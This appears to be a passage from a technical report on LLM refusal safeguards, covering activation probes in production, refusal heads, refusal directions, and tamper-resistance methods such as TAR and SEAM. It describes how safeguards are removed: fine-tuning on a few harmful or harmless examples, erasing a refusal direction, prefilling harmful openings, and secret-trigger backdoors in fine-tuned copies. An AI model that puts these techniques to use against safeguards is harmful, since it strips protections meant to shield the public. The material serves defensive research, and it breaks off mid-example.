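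Xu and colleagues tested SafeSpec against seven published jailbreak methods. The average success rate fell from 65 to 7 percent on Qwen3-32B and from 51 to 7 percent on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The safety head had already been trained on examples from one of the seven methods. Much of the drop came from the reminder, since without it the attacks succeeded about 45 percent of the time on both models. On ordinary tasks, Qwen ran 2.06 times as fast with SafeSpec as it did alone, and 2.14 times as fast with the same speed-up but no safety head. Under attack, Qwen with SafeSpec ran slightly slower than Qwen alone, because the program kept going back.

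### Detectors in production

Anthropic and Google have put internal detectors into production without adding a refusal head. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe, the simplest kind of internal detector:

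$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ lists the activations from all the layers at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. On the developer's model, with 80 layers of 8,192 activations each, the probe would take about 1.3 million calculations per token, compared with about 140 billion for the model itself.

A probe that scores every token has many chances to be wrong. If it raised one false alarm per 10,000 tokens at random, it would interrupt almost 10 percent of harmless 1,000-token answers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a moving average of the scores, so that a single odd token can't stop an answer.

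When the probe scores an exchange as suspicious, the system sends it to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the final score is a nearly equal mix of their two scores. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in the background. The probe passed on about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than two separate classifiers do.

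Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that simple designs fail on very long prompts. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of the attacks hidden in long prompts, because 50 harmful tokens barely change an average over 900,000. Designs that used only the highest-scoring tokens caught nearly all of these attacks, but one also flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts. The design they selected averages the scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of the ordinary long prompts.

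These figures come from test sets, not live use. The selected probe also missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, the company added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, alongside trained refusals and other filters. OpenAI also uses such classifiers to monitor its models' tool use. They check every token for signs of problems such as unauthorised access or data theft, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. An alert that late can help staff investigate, but it won't stop a harmful answer from reaching a user.

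### Where ordinary models keep their refusals

A model trained in the ordinary way might already have a distinct part that handles refusal, in which case adding another would be unnecessary. Many researchers have looked for it in the attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. A layer has many of them working side by side. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) gives the standard formula for the output of one head:

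$$O = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V\,W^O$$

The head computes $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the layer's activations. It compares $Q$ with $K$ to calculate how much weight each earlier token gets. $V$ holds the information to pass on, and $W^O$ converts that information to the layer's format. $d_k$ is a scaling number.

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) scores each attention head by how much less likely the model is to refuse harmful requests when that head is switched off. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), this method often traces safety to a small number of heads. Models fine-tuned from the same original model share some of these heads. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a small group of heads that suppress refusal in models that reason at length before answering.

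*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) tested three models with up to 20 safety-linked heads switched off, and at most one refusal per model turned into an answer, so these heads do not work as a refusal switch. The two findings are compatible because if switching off a head reduces the chance of a refusal from 99 to 80 percent, the head gets a high score, but the model still usually refuses. The studies also ranked the heads in different ways.

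Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, asked whether refusal depends on attention. They compared four types of architecture: transformers, which use attention; state-space models, which instead keep a running summary of the text; recurrent models, which keep a running summary using a different rule; and a hybrid. For each model, they calculated a refusal direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones.

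They then looked for a rotation that would line up the activations of Llama, a transformer, with those of Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model. A rotation can turn a set of points but can't reshape it, so a good match suggests that the two models represent harm in the same way. They rotated Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba and removed it there. The share of harmful requests that Falcon-Mamba answered rose from 10.5 to 44 percent, about as much as when they removed Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction. Removing a random direction had no such effect. The evidence was weaker for the recurrent model, because removing a random direction also had a large effect there.

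Bosco and Srinivasan also built a gate that strengthens the refusal direction whenever a detector fires. In all four classes, the gate reduced the success rate of an attack that supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. The rate fell from 98 to 5 percent on Falcon-Mamba but only from 47.5 to 27.5 percent on the recurrent model. They had to take the direction from what a layer adds to the activations, because a direction taken from the accumulated total usually produced broken text.

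The gate did no better than the much simpler rule of returning a fixed refusal message whenever the same detector fired. This suggests that a dedicated refusal component isn't necessary. Ordinary models of any architecture already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a detector can use that distinction. Once the detector has fired, a refusal head mainly improves the wording. The single refusal direction is also a weakness, because anyone who can edit the weights can remove it.

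### Choosing the threshold, the layer and the response

The threshold matters a great deal because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them seriously harmful, and the detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Each day it would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. A developer mainly worried about weapons that could kill thousands would probably give missed attacks more weight.

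A detector's threshold can be lower if an alarm only triggers a second check, as in Anthropic's system. If an alarm leads directly to a refusal, the detector has to be very accurate.

The choice of layer is easier. Xu and colleagues tried the detector at five of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B. About 15 percent of attacks succeeded with it at layer 4 or 8, compared with 4 to 7 percent at layers 16, 32 and 64. Early layers apparently don't yet encode what a request means. Cunningham and colleagues got the best results by reading all the layers at once, which takes little computation with a linear probe. Reading only an early layer, however, lets the program stop before computing the rest.

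Refusing outright is the strictest response to an alarm. When Xu and colleagues had SafeSpec refuse at the first alarm, only 1 to 2 percent of attacks succeeded, but the models refused 64 to 73 percent of the harmless questions in XSTest, a set of safe requests that contain alarming words. Having the models go back and rewrite instead reduced these false refusals to 10 to 12 percent, while 7 percent of attacks succeeded. The 73 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the reported average of only 0.32 alarms per XSTest question on the same model, which could account for refusals on at most 32 percent of the questions. Rewriting still seems the better choice for a detector that raises many false alarms, but the developer may prefer to refuse requests where one detailed answer could do great harm.

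Xu and colleagues also tested a separate guard model with 0.6 billion parameters that checked Qwen's answers. When used to refuse outright, it let through 2 percent of attacks and wrongly refused 22 percent of the XSTest questions, so it was far more accurate than the safety head used in the same way. However, the guard model needs more memory and checks an answer only once it is finished.

Developers should also be suspicious of a false-refusal rate measured only on the kind of data the detector trained on. Bosco and Srinivasan's gate added no false refusals on XSTest, which had supplied training examples, but it refused 46 percent of a harder set of harmless requests. A test that uses only fixed attacks is another bad sign. Tuning prompts against the detector made no progress on Falcon-Mamba but weakened the detector on a transformer. Someone should also read the answers, because one rival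 method produced coherent text for only about a tenth of the harmful requests.

### Whom these parts can stop

Detectors and refusal heads are meant to stop users who can send prompts but can't change the program. Bosco and Srinivasan state that their attacker may tune the prompt against the detector but can't change the detector or the weights. The developer's own service meets this condition. If the developer also sells fine-tuning, it can keep the detector attached to each customer's copy, but the training changes the activations that the detector reads, so the developer should test the detector again on every copy.

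The hospital's administrators run the program, so if SafeSwitch were on an ordinary server, they could change the threshold in the code from 0.5 to 1. Since a probability is never greater than 1, the refusal head would never switch on. The model would then behave as it did before the developer added SafeSwitch, because its original weights are still there. A trusted execution environment prevents this if the measured software includes the detector and the head. The same applies to the secure part of a phone.

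The developer could remove the switch by adding $T_R$ permanently to $T$, but the head would then be on for every request. When Han and colleagues tried this on Ministral, it answered only 2 percent of the harmless requests that look suspicious.

A separate refusal head offers almost no protection in the free download, because anyone who downloads the model can leave out the head's 2.1 gigabytes.

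## Why fine-tuning removes built-in refusal

Anyone who runs the model's code can leave out a separate refusal head or detector. Ordinary refusal training is harder to remove because it spreads the refusals through the weights, so an attacker has to retrain the model, although this takes surprisingly little work.

In the best-known demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used a few harmful requests paired with answers to fine-tune two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service) and Meta's downloadable Llama 2 7B Chat. They then gave each model 330 different harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The table shows the share that received the worst possible grade.

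| Model | Before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 cost less than 20 cents, and the one on Llama updated the weights only five times. None of the test requests appeared in the training examples, so the models had stopped refusing in general rather than just memorising ten answers.

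Both models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found at least one effective form of tampering for each.

### Two steps on paper

A toy calculation shows which way fine-tuning pushes. Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request with only two words, one that opens a refusal and has a score of 4, and one that opens an answer and has a score of 1. The probability of refusing is

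$$p = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^1} \approx 0.95$$

Fine-tuning on an example that complies reduces $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of refusing. A gradient step of size 1 on the two scores lowers the refusing score and raises the complying score, each by $p$.

| | Score for refusing | Score for complying | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| After one step | 3.05 | 1.95 | 0.75 |
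| After two steps | 2.30 | 2.70 | 0.40 |

Fine-tuning steps are largest when the model is most certain to refuse, because the word the attacker wants is then least probable. A developer therefore gains little by training a more confident refusal. Increasing the starting gap between the scores from 3 points to 6 raises the odds of refusal from about 20:1 to about 400:1, but the attacker needs only four steps instead of two to bring the probability of refusal below one half.

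A real model computes all its word scores from shared weights instead of storing each score separately, so a step that raises one score also moves thousands of others, some in unhelpful directions. The calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its speed. Sharing weights can also help the attacker, because training on ten requests changes the replies to other requests.

### The knowledge stays where it was

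A model learns chemistry from the text it reads in the first and longest stage of training, before it learns to refuse. Refusal training changes how the model responds to requests but can leave its knowledge of chemistry intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper" over abilities that remain in place. A little more training on a related task can then bring those abilities back.

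This explains how ten examples can be enough to remove refusal. The model already answers harmless requests, and the examples only need to extend that behavior to harmful ones. They don't need to teach the model how to make poisons, explosives and malware, which ten examples could not do.

Later training can almost completely hide what a model learned earlier without erasing it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example with a model that consists of a single number, which starts at 0. The model trains once on a secret label, either +1 or −1, and then many times on harmless examples whose label is 0. With a step size of 0.1, the secret moves the number to +0.1 or −0.1, and each harmless step shrinks it by a tenth. After 50 harmless steps it is about +0.0005 or −0.0005. The model's prediction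 is now practically zero, but its sign still reveals the secret with certainty. Rounding the number to two decimal places would destroy the secret, so the result depends on an idealized, noise-free model. The example still shows that a test of behavior can't distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge.

### One direction in the activations

If refusal is a thin layer over knowledge that remains, it may have a simple form inside the network. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for it in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each one they computed a refusal direction in the way described in the previous section, then erased it from the activations while the model ran. With $\hat r$ for the direction, scaled to length 1, and $x$ for the list of activations,

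$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x)$$

The term in brackets measures how far $x$ points along the refusal direction, and the subtraction removes that amount. In a model where $x$ is a list of 8,192 numbers, this removes one dimension and leaves the other 8,191 unchanged, so the model keeps most of its other abilities.

The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they largely stopped refusing without the direction. When Arditi and colleagues added the direction to the activations on harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

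Someone who holds the weights can make the erasure permanent with a small edit, without training or examples of harmful answers. The edit to each matrix has rank 1, so even a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, can represent it. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 78 percent of them, up from 8.5 percent before the edit.

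The edited 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with 62.9 percent of harmful requests when it ran without Llama's default system prompt, the standing instructions that the program places before the user's request. With the prompt, it complied with 4.4 percent, which made it look much more robust. Anyone who downloads the model can leave the prompt out, so the higher figure is the relevant one for the developer's free download.

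These are chat models from 2023 and 2024, and a single direction doesn't explain refusal equally well in every model. When Bosco and Srinivasan removed the direction from a state-space model in 2026, it still refused more than half of the harmful requests. But an attacker can easily remove the refusals that do depend on one direction, then fine-tune the model to remove the rest.

### The first few words of an answer

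Refusal also depends heavily on how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, using base models, which have had no refusal training. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of harmful requests. When the researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1 percent. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. The models had read enough ordinary text to complete an apology once it was started.

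Refusal training can therefore get nearly all of its effect by changing the first few words. If $h_1$ is the first word of a harmful answer to the request $x$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(\text{rest} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose the two factors are 0.7 and 0.9, which makes the harmful answer 63 percent likely. Training that lowers only the first factor, to 0.01, reduces the product to 0.9 percent, and the model looks safe. But the second factor is still 0.9, so anyone who gets the model to start with that first word has a 90 percent chance of getting the harmful answer.

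Qi and colleagues found this pattern in real chat models, whose word probabilities differed from those of the base models mostly at the start of a harmful answer and much less further on. The pattern comes from the training method. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In the second stage of training, the model's own replies to harmful requests nearly all start with a refusal, so training has almost no harmful continuations to correct.

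The shallow pattern leaves the model open in two ways. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat continued harmfully in 42 percent of cases, and with 40 tokens in 57 percent. The pattern also helps fine-tuning attacks. As in the toy calculation, fine-tuning pushes the model hardest where the wanted word is least probable, which for a model that refuses is in the opening words. In one such attack, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two weight updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

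Qi and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B Chat on invented replies that start harmfully and switch to a refusal partway through. Attacks that supply the opening of a harmful reply then succeeded only 3 to 5 percent of the time, though the training slightly lowered the model's general quality. The model also lost fewer refusals when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. Deeper refusal also depends on weights that an attacker can retrain, so fine-tuning on harmful data still worked, though less well in several cases.

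*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports the basic finding, reporting that a standard method of preference training still suppresses harmful text only weakly beyond the opening. Training in stages raised average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale, across three models.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that a model's internal signs of harm get clearer the longer a harmful answer runs, rather than fading after the first words. These signs hardly appear in the activations at the words of the answer, but they do appear when the program inserts, partway through the answer, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the activations there. So a model that is writing a harmful answer still represents the text as harmful, even though its choice of words doesn't reflect this. A developer can use this signal on its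 own servers, but anyone who runs a freely downloaded model can leave out the code that inserts the marker.

### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched the weights instead of the activations. They estimated how much each weight of Llama 2 Chat mattered for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks, then selected the weights that mattered for refusal but not for ordinary tasks, about 3 percent of the total. When they set these weights to zero, the model complied with over 90 percent of harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50 percent, down from 58 percent.

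When Wei and colleagues instead removed the weights that mattered most for refusal, including those that ordinary tasks also need, accuracy fell to about 35 percent. Refusal and general ability therefore depend on many of the same weights. The 3 percent covers only the refusal weights outside this overlap, and these are scattered through the network. In the developer's model, there would be about 2 billion of them.

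A developer who sells fine-tuning may not be able to protect refusal by freezing the weights it depends on. Wei and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version on harmless examples. They froze progressively more of the weights most important to refusal, up to two-thirds of the model. With ten training examples, freezing reduced the share of harmful requests that got past the refusals from 53 to 23 percent, but with 100 examples it reduced the share only from 94 to 89 percent. Training probably created new routes through the weights that remained free.

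These figures all come from Llama 2 Chat with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues warn that other models may differ. Their measure also exaggerates the danger, because it counts any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless. The finding that freezing fails will probably hold up better, since it doesn't depend on the exact share of weights.

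### Losing refusals by accident

The freezing experiment used harmless examples, and they still caused most of the damage to refusal. Qi and colleagues had already found in 2023, using a stricter measure, that harmless examples can weaken refusal. After fine-tuning on two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers graded most harmful to 32 and 24 percent of harmful requests, up from about 5 percent. Llama 2 7B Chat did so for 16 and 12 percent, up from less than 1 percent. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened most consistently.

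One might expect harmless training to leave refusal alone, because it has no reason to move the weights in directions that matter for refusal. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that it does avoid those directions at first, but that the curvature of the training error then bends its path towards them. If three geometric conditions hold together, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time $t$:

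$$\text{loss of safety} \propto t^4$$

Roughly, a steady sideways pull produces a displacement that grows with $t^2$, where $t$ is training time, and the damage grows with the square of the displacement, so training for twice as long would do 16 times the damage. This can hold only early in training. Qi and colleagues found that more passes through harmless data did not always make their models more harmful, perhaps because overtrained models answer everything worse.

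An honest customer may never notice the loss of refusal. Qi and colleagues imagine someone who fine-tunes a model as a tutor for school pupils and trusts the original safety training to carry over. The customer tests the tutor on algebra and essay questions, which it handles well, but doesn't test whether it will now explain how to commit fraud. After fine-tuning, customers should therefore repeat the safety tests, even if their data contain nothing objectionable, and keep an external filter switched on.

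A developer that runs a fine-tuning service can do more, because it controls the training. It can screen the examples that customers upload. In 2023, three existing screening tools flagged between 4 and 17 percent of the harmful requests in a set of 100 training examples, and 17 to 27 percent of the harmful answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100. But Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that had no harmful content but trained the model to put obedience first. None of the screening tools, including GPT-4, flagged any of them. After training on these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst harmfulness rating to 87 percent of harmful requests. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI before publication, so its service may since have become stricter. Better screening still can't stop truly harmless data from weakening refusal.

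The developer can also add its own examples of refusal to the customer's training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of them with 100 harmful examples, 23 percent of the model's answers after training were rated most harmful, compared with 92 percent without them. Adding refusal examples to a harmless dataset lowered the share from 32 to about 20 percent. The model did not fully regain its original refusal behavior in either case.

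Testing each customer's fine-tuned copy can miss the loss of refusal, because a determined customer can train the copy to refuse normally and comply only when a request contains a secret phrase. One such copy gave the worst grade of answer to 4 percent of the test requests as written and to 63 percent when the phrase was added.

The most promising results came from changing the training method itself. Since refusal rests on the opening words, Qi and colleagues in their 2024 paper held those words close to the original model and let the rest of the answer change freely. Their method multiplies the usual push on the token at position $t$ by

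$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{now}}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, the two $p$ terms are the token's probabilities in the original model and in the copy being trained, and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the limit is. At the start the two probabilities are equal and $w_t$ is 1, so training begins normally. If training then raises a token's probability from 1 to 10 percent, its push to raise that probability further falls to 2 percent of normal strength with $\beta_t = 2$, the value for the second to fifth tokens, but only to 89 percent with $\beta_t = 0.1$, the value for all later tokens.

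After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 4.6 percent of harmful requests under this method and 88.9 percent under normal fine-tuning. After harmless training on conversation summaries, it complied with 3.2 and 23.4 percent respectively, and the summaries it wrote under this method were nearly as good. The method reduces the benefit of fine-tuning more on some other tasks. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 25.5 to 37.4 percent with the method, compared with 41.7 percent under normal fine-tuning. The method also assumes that refusal depends on the opening words of a response, so an attack designed to leave those words alone and change what follows would be a fairer test than the attacks in the paper.

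None of these measures applies to a model that the developer offers as a free download, because whoever holds the copy chooses the training method. The developer also cannot repair copies that honest users have weakened by accident. Tse and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone at once, whereas a fix to an open model helps only the downstream developers who choose to adopt it.

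### Every route against one

To make refusal last in a downloadable model, the developer has to block every feasible change to 70 billion weights that would bring the answers back, while the attacker has to find only one. The routes already described include training on harmful examples, training on harmless ones, erasing a direction, and supplying the opening words, which leaves the weights unchanged. The freezing experiment suggests that closing one route tends to shift the change elsewhere.

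The developer also has to leave the model open to legitimate fine-tuning, or there is much less reason to release it. A clinic that teaches the model to write discharge letters uses the same procedure as someone who teaches it to comply with harmful requests, and only the examples differ. A defence that made all training fail would therefore stop the clinic as well.

Published claims of resistance therefore cover only the attacks that someone tried. For instance, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports that its method, TAR, withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in tests with 26 attacks; a different attack could still succeed.

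### Is removal inevitable?

An attacker who has a model's weights can overwrite all of them, so with enough data and computing power they could always train a new model in place of the old one. In that sense, Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard. The useful question is whether mathematics limits how much data and computing power a defender can make an attacker use.

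Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, studied defences that try to slow fine-tuning down. They leave out attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch or to copy one through its answers. For the fastest possible method that uses only gradients, and under the simplifying assumption that the error has a smooth bowl shape, the number of steps $k$ that guarantees success is

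$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 L d^2}{\varepsilon}} - 1$$

$L$ is the steepest curvature of the bowl, $d$ is the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker wants, and $\varepsilon$ is the error the attacker will accept. In practice $d$ is small, because the released model already has most of the capabilities the attacker needs. That leaves $L$ for the defender to raise, and raising it a hundredfold makes the attacker take about ten times as many steps.

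A defender can raise $L$ without changing any of the model's answers. If a model multiplies its input by 2, the defender can rewrite it as two layers, one that multiplies by 0.01 and one that multiplies by 200. The second layer magnifies any change to the 0.01 by 200, so the curvature of the squared error with respect to that number is 40,000 times what it was for the original 2. Training then has to take tiny steps or it diverges. Rosati and colleagues built a method on this principle, called SpecDef, which takes under 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters.

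The same freedom to rewrite the model lets an attacker defeat the defence. Rosati and colleagues prove that a skilled attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and that the added size grows only in proportion to the model. The result covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, including SpecDef, but not defences that work in other ways. The researchers still see a use for such methods in preventing accidental loss of safeguards.

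The October 2026 paper by Rosati and colleagues shows that even removing the dangerous knowledge altogether is not enough on its own to guarantee that fine-tuning can't make a model harmful. In a simplified version of the paper's construction, a model must label inputs +1 or −1 and has a feature $f$, learned from harmless data, that equals the right label. The model's output is $wf$, and its developer has set $w$ to 0, so the output is 0 for every input and contains no information about the labels. The attacker trains on the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(wf - y)^2$, where $y$ is the label. At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-yf$, which equals −1, so one step of size 1 sets $w$ to 1 and makes every label right. The attack works because harmless knowledge can be nearly all that a harmful task requires.

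Rosati and colleagues also tested the idea on two models with 6.9 billion parameters that O'Brien and colleagues had trained, one of them on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. The filtered model normally relearns the subject more slowly. After a rewriting that left its answers unchanged, it reached 69.3 percent accuracy on the training questions in 293 updates, compared with 58.5 percent without the rewriting and 68.9 percent for the unfiltered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once such rewritings are taken into account. The results on questions outside the training set are less clear, because the rewritten model scored 54 percent and the unfiltered one 60, with only three runs of each.

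The two theorems rule out guarantees based on slowing the training and guarantees based only on how much information the released model contains. They do not prove that every possible safeguard is easy to remove. A valid guarantee would have to bound the attacker's progress for every way of rewriting the model that the attacker has the resources to carry out. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues wrote that no existing method offered any theoretical guarantee.

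## Training a safeguard to survive tampering

Before releasing a model, a developer can try to make its refusals harder to remove, though success isn't guaranteed. Two prominent methods, TAR and SEAM, prepare the weights for an attacker who trains the model on harmful examples. A third, circuit breakers, scrambles the model's activations when it processes harmful text.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack

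TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, simulates the attack during training. As *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes it, the developer starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats one cycle hundreds of times. The program copies the weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps. It measures how unsafe the copy has become, changes the original weights in the direction that would have made the attacked copy safer, and throws the copy away. In symbols, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

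$$\lambda_{1}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsafe}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

$A$ is a simulated attack, $A(\theta)$ is the model's weights after that attack, and $\mathbb{E}_A$ is an average over different attacks. The first term measures how unsafe the model is after an attack. The second measures how much ordinary ability the unattacked model has lost, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the two terms.

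Working out exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 further steps would take far too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. If an attack moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.42, and the attacked copy would be safer with a slightly higher value, TAR raises the original 0.50 a little.

To protect ordinary ability, the second term penalises two things, worse predictions of harmless text and any drift in the activations $h$ from those of the starting model:

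$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = -\log p_\theta(x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{0}(x)\rVert^2$$

The first term depends on what the developer wants to protect. For refusals, TAR compares a refusal $y^+$ with a harmful answer $y^-$ to the same request:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsafe}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_A(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{p_A(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_A$ is a probability in the attacked copy, $p_0$ is the same probability in the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss is small if the attacked copy has a stronger tendency to refuse than the original did.

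TAR can also hide dangerous knowledge, and for this TAR's developers needed a different measure. When they simply rewarded a high error on harmful text, the model learned to make the error enormous for the attacker's first few steps, after which it fell quickly. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy gives every possible next token about the same probability:

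$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsafe}} = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

This sum is lowest when all the $p_i$ are equal. With this measure, the attacker's error eventually stayed high through all 64 steps.

### What TAR achieved

TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B Instruct against up to 26 attacks of 500 steps each. The tests measured knowledge of subjects close to weapons work with four-option questions, so guessing scores 25 percent. The last column gives accuracy on other school and university subjects.

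| Hidden subject | Original model | With TAR | With TAR, after attacks (average) | Other subjects, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

With the best rival method for biology, the model's score rose back to 61.3 percent after the same attacks. TAR therefore kept most of the knowledge hidden, but it lowered the model's score on everything else by about 11 percentage points.

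The results for refusal are much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks of roughly 170 to 340 steps, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9 percent of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5 percent on the ordinary one. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak, at 31.4 percent against 14.7. Its conversation score also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale. The claim that TAR withstands hundreds of steps applies to hidden knowledge, and TAR does little to make refusals last.

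Even for knowledge, the protection depends on which attacks the developer simulates in training. An early version of TAR failed against attacks that combined harmless and harmful data. Adding a 64-step attack of this kind to the training reduced biology accuracy after such attacks from 58.7 to 29.7 percent. But all the simulated attacks changed every weight, and TAR was less consistent against cheap methods such as LoRA, which an attacker with little money would probably try first.

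TAR's protection also depends on the number of steps in an attack. After outside researchers reported that its resistance varied with the order of the attacker's examples, its developers found a bug that had let the tests reuse example orders from training. With the bug fixed, the protection was consistent for 500 steps but varied from run to run as attacks approached 1,000.

TAR takes a lot of computation to apply. The knowledge version runs 750 cycles of 64 steps, so the defender simulates 48,000 attack steps to make the model withstand attacks of 500 steps. TAR's developers used eight A100 GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model. Each step on the invented developer's 70-billion-parameter model would take almost nine times as much computation.

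Honest users can still fine-tune a TAR model. Training the biology-protected version on economics raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 percent and its hazardous-biology score by only two points. But when TAR blocks an attack, the attacked model also tends to lose general ability, and the same can happen when an honest user's training data overlap with the hidden subject. For example, a clinic that trains the model on notes about infections might damage it without knowing why.

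### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

In TAR, damage to an attacked model is a side effect. Peter Henderson and colleagues had proposed in 2023 that developers could cause such damage on purpose, and called the result a self-destructing model. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) developed this idea for current language models under the name SEAM.

A gradient is the list of directions and amounts by which changing each weight would raise an error. Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient, so that the error falls. SEAM compares two gradients, $g_h$ for the error on harmful answers and $g_u$ for the error on useful ones, and trains the model until they point in opposing directions. Its full objective is to minimise

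$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \ell_h(\theta) + \alpha\,\ell_r(\theta) + \beta\cos(g_h, g_u)$$

where $\ell_h$ is the error on harmful answers and $\ell_r$ the error on refusals of the same requests. The first term makes harmful answers less probable, so the attacker has further to go. The second term teaches refusal. The third sets the trap, because a cosine of −1 means that two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

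An example with only two weights shows how the trap works. Suppose $g_h = (3, 4)$ and the attacker takes a step of size $\eta = 0.01$ against it, which changes the weights by $(-0.03, -0.04)$. For a small step, the useful error changes by about

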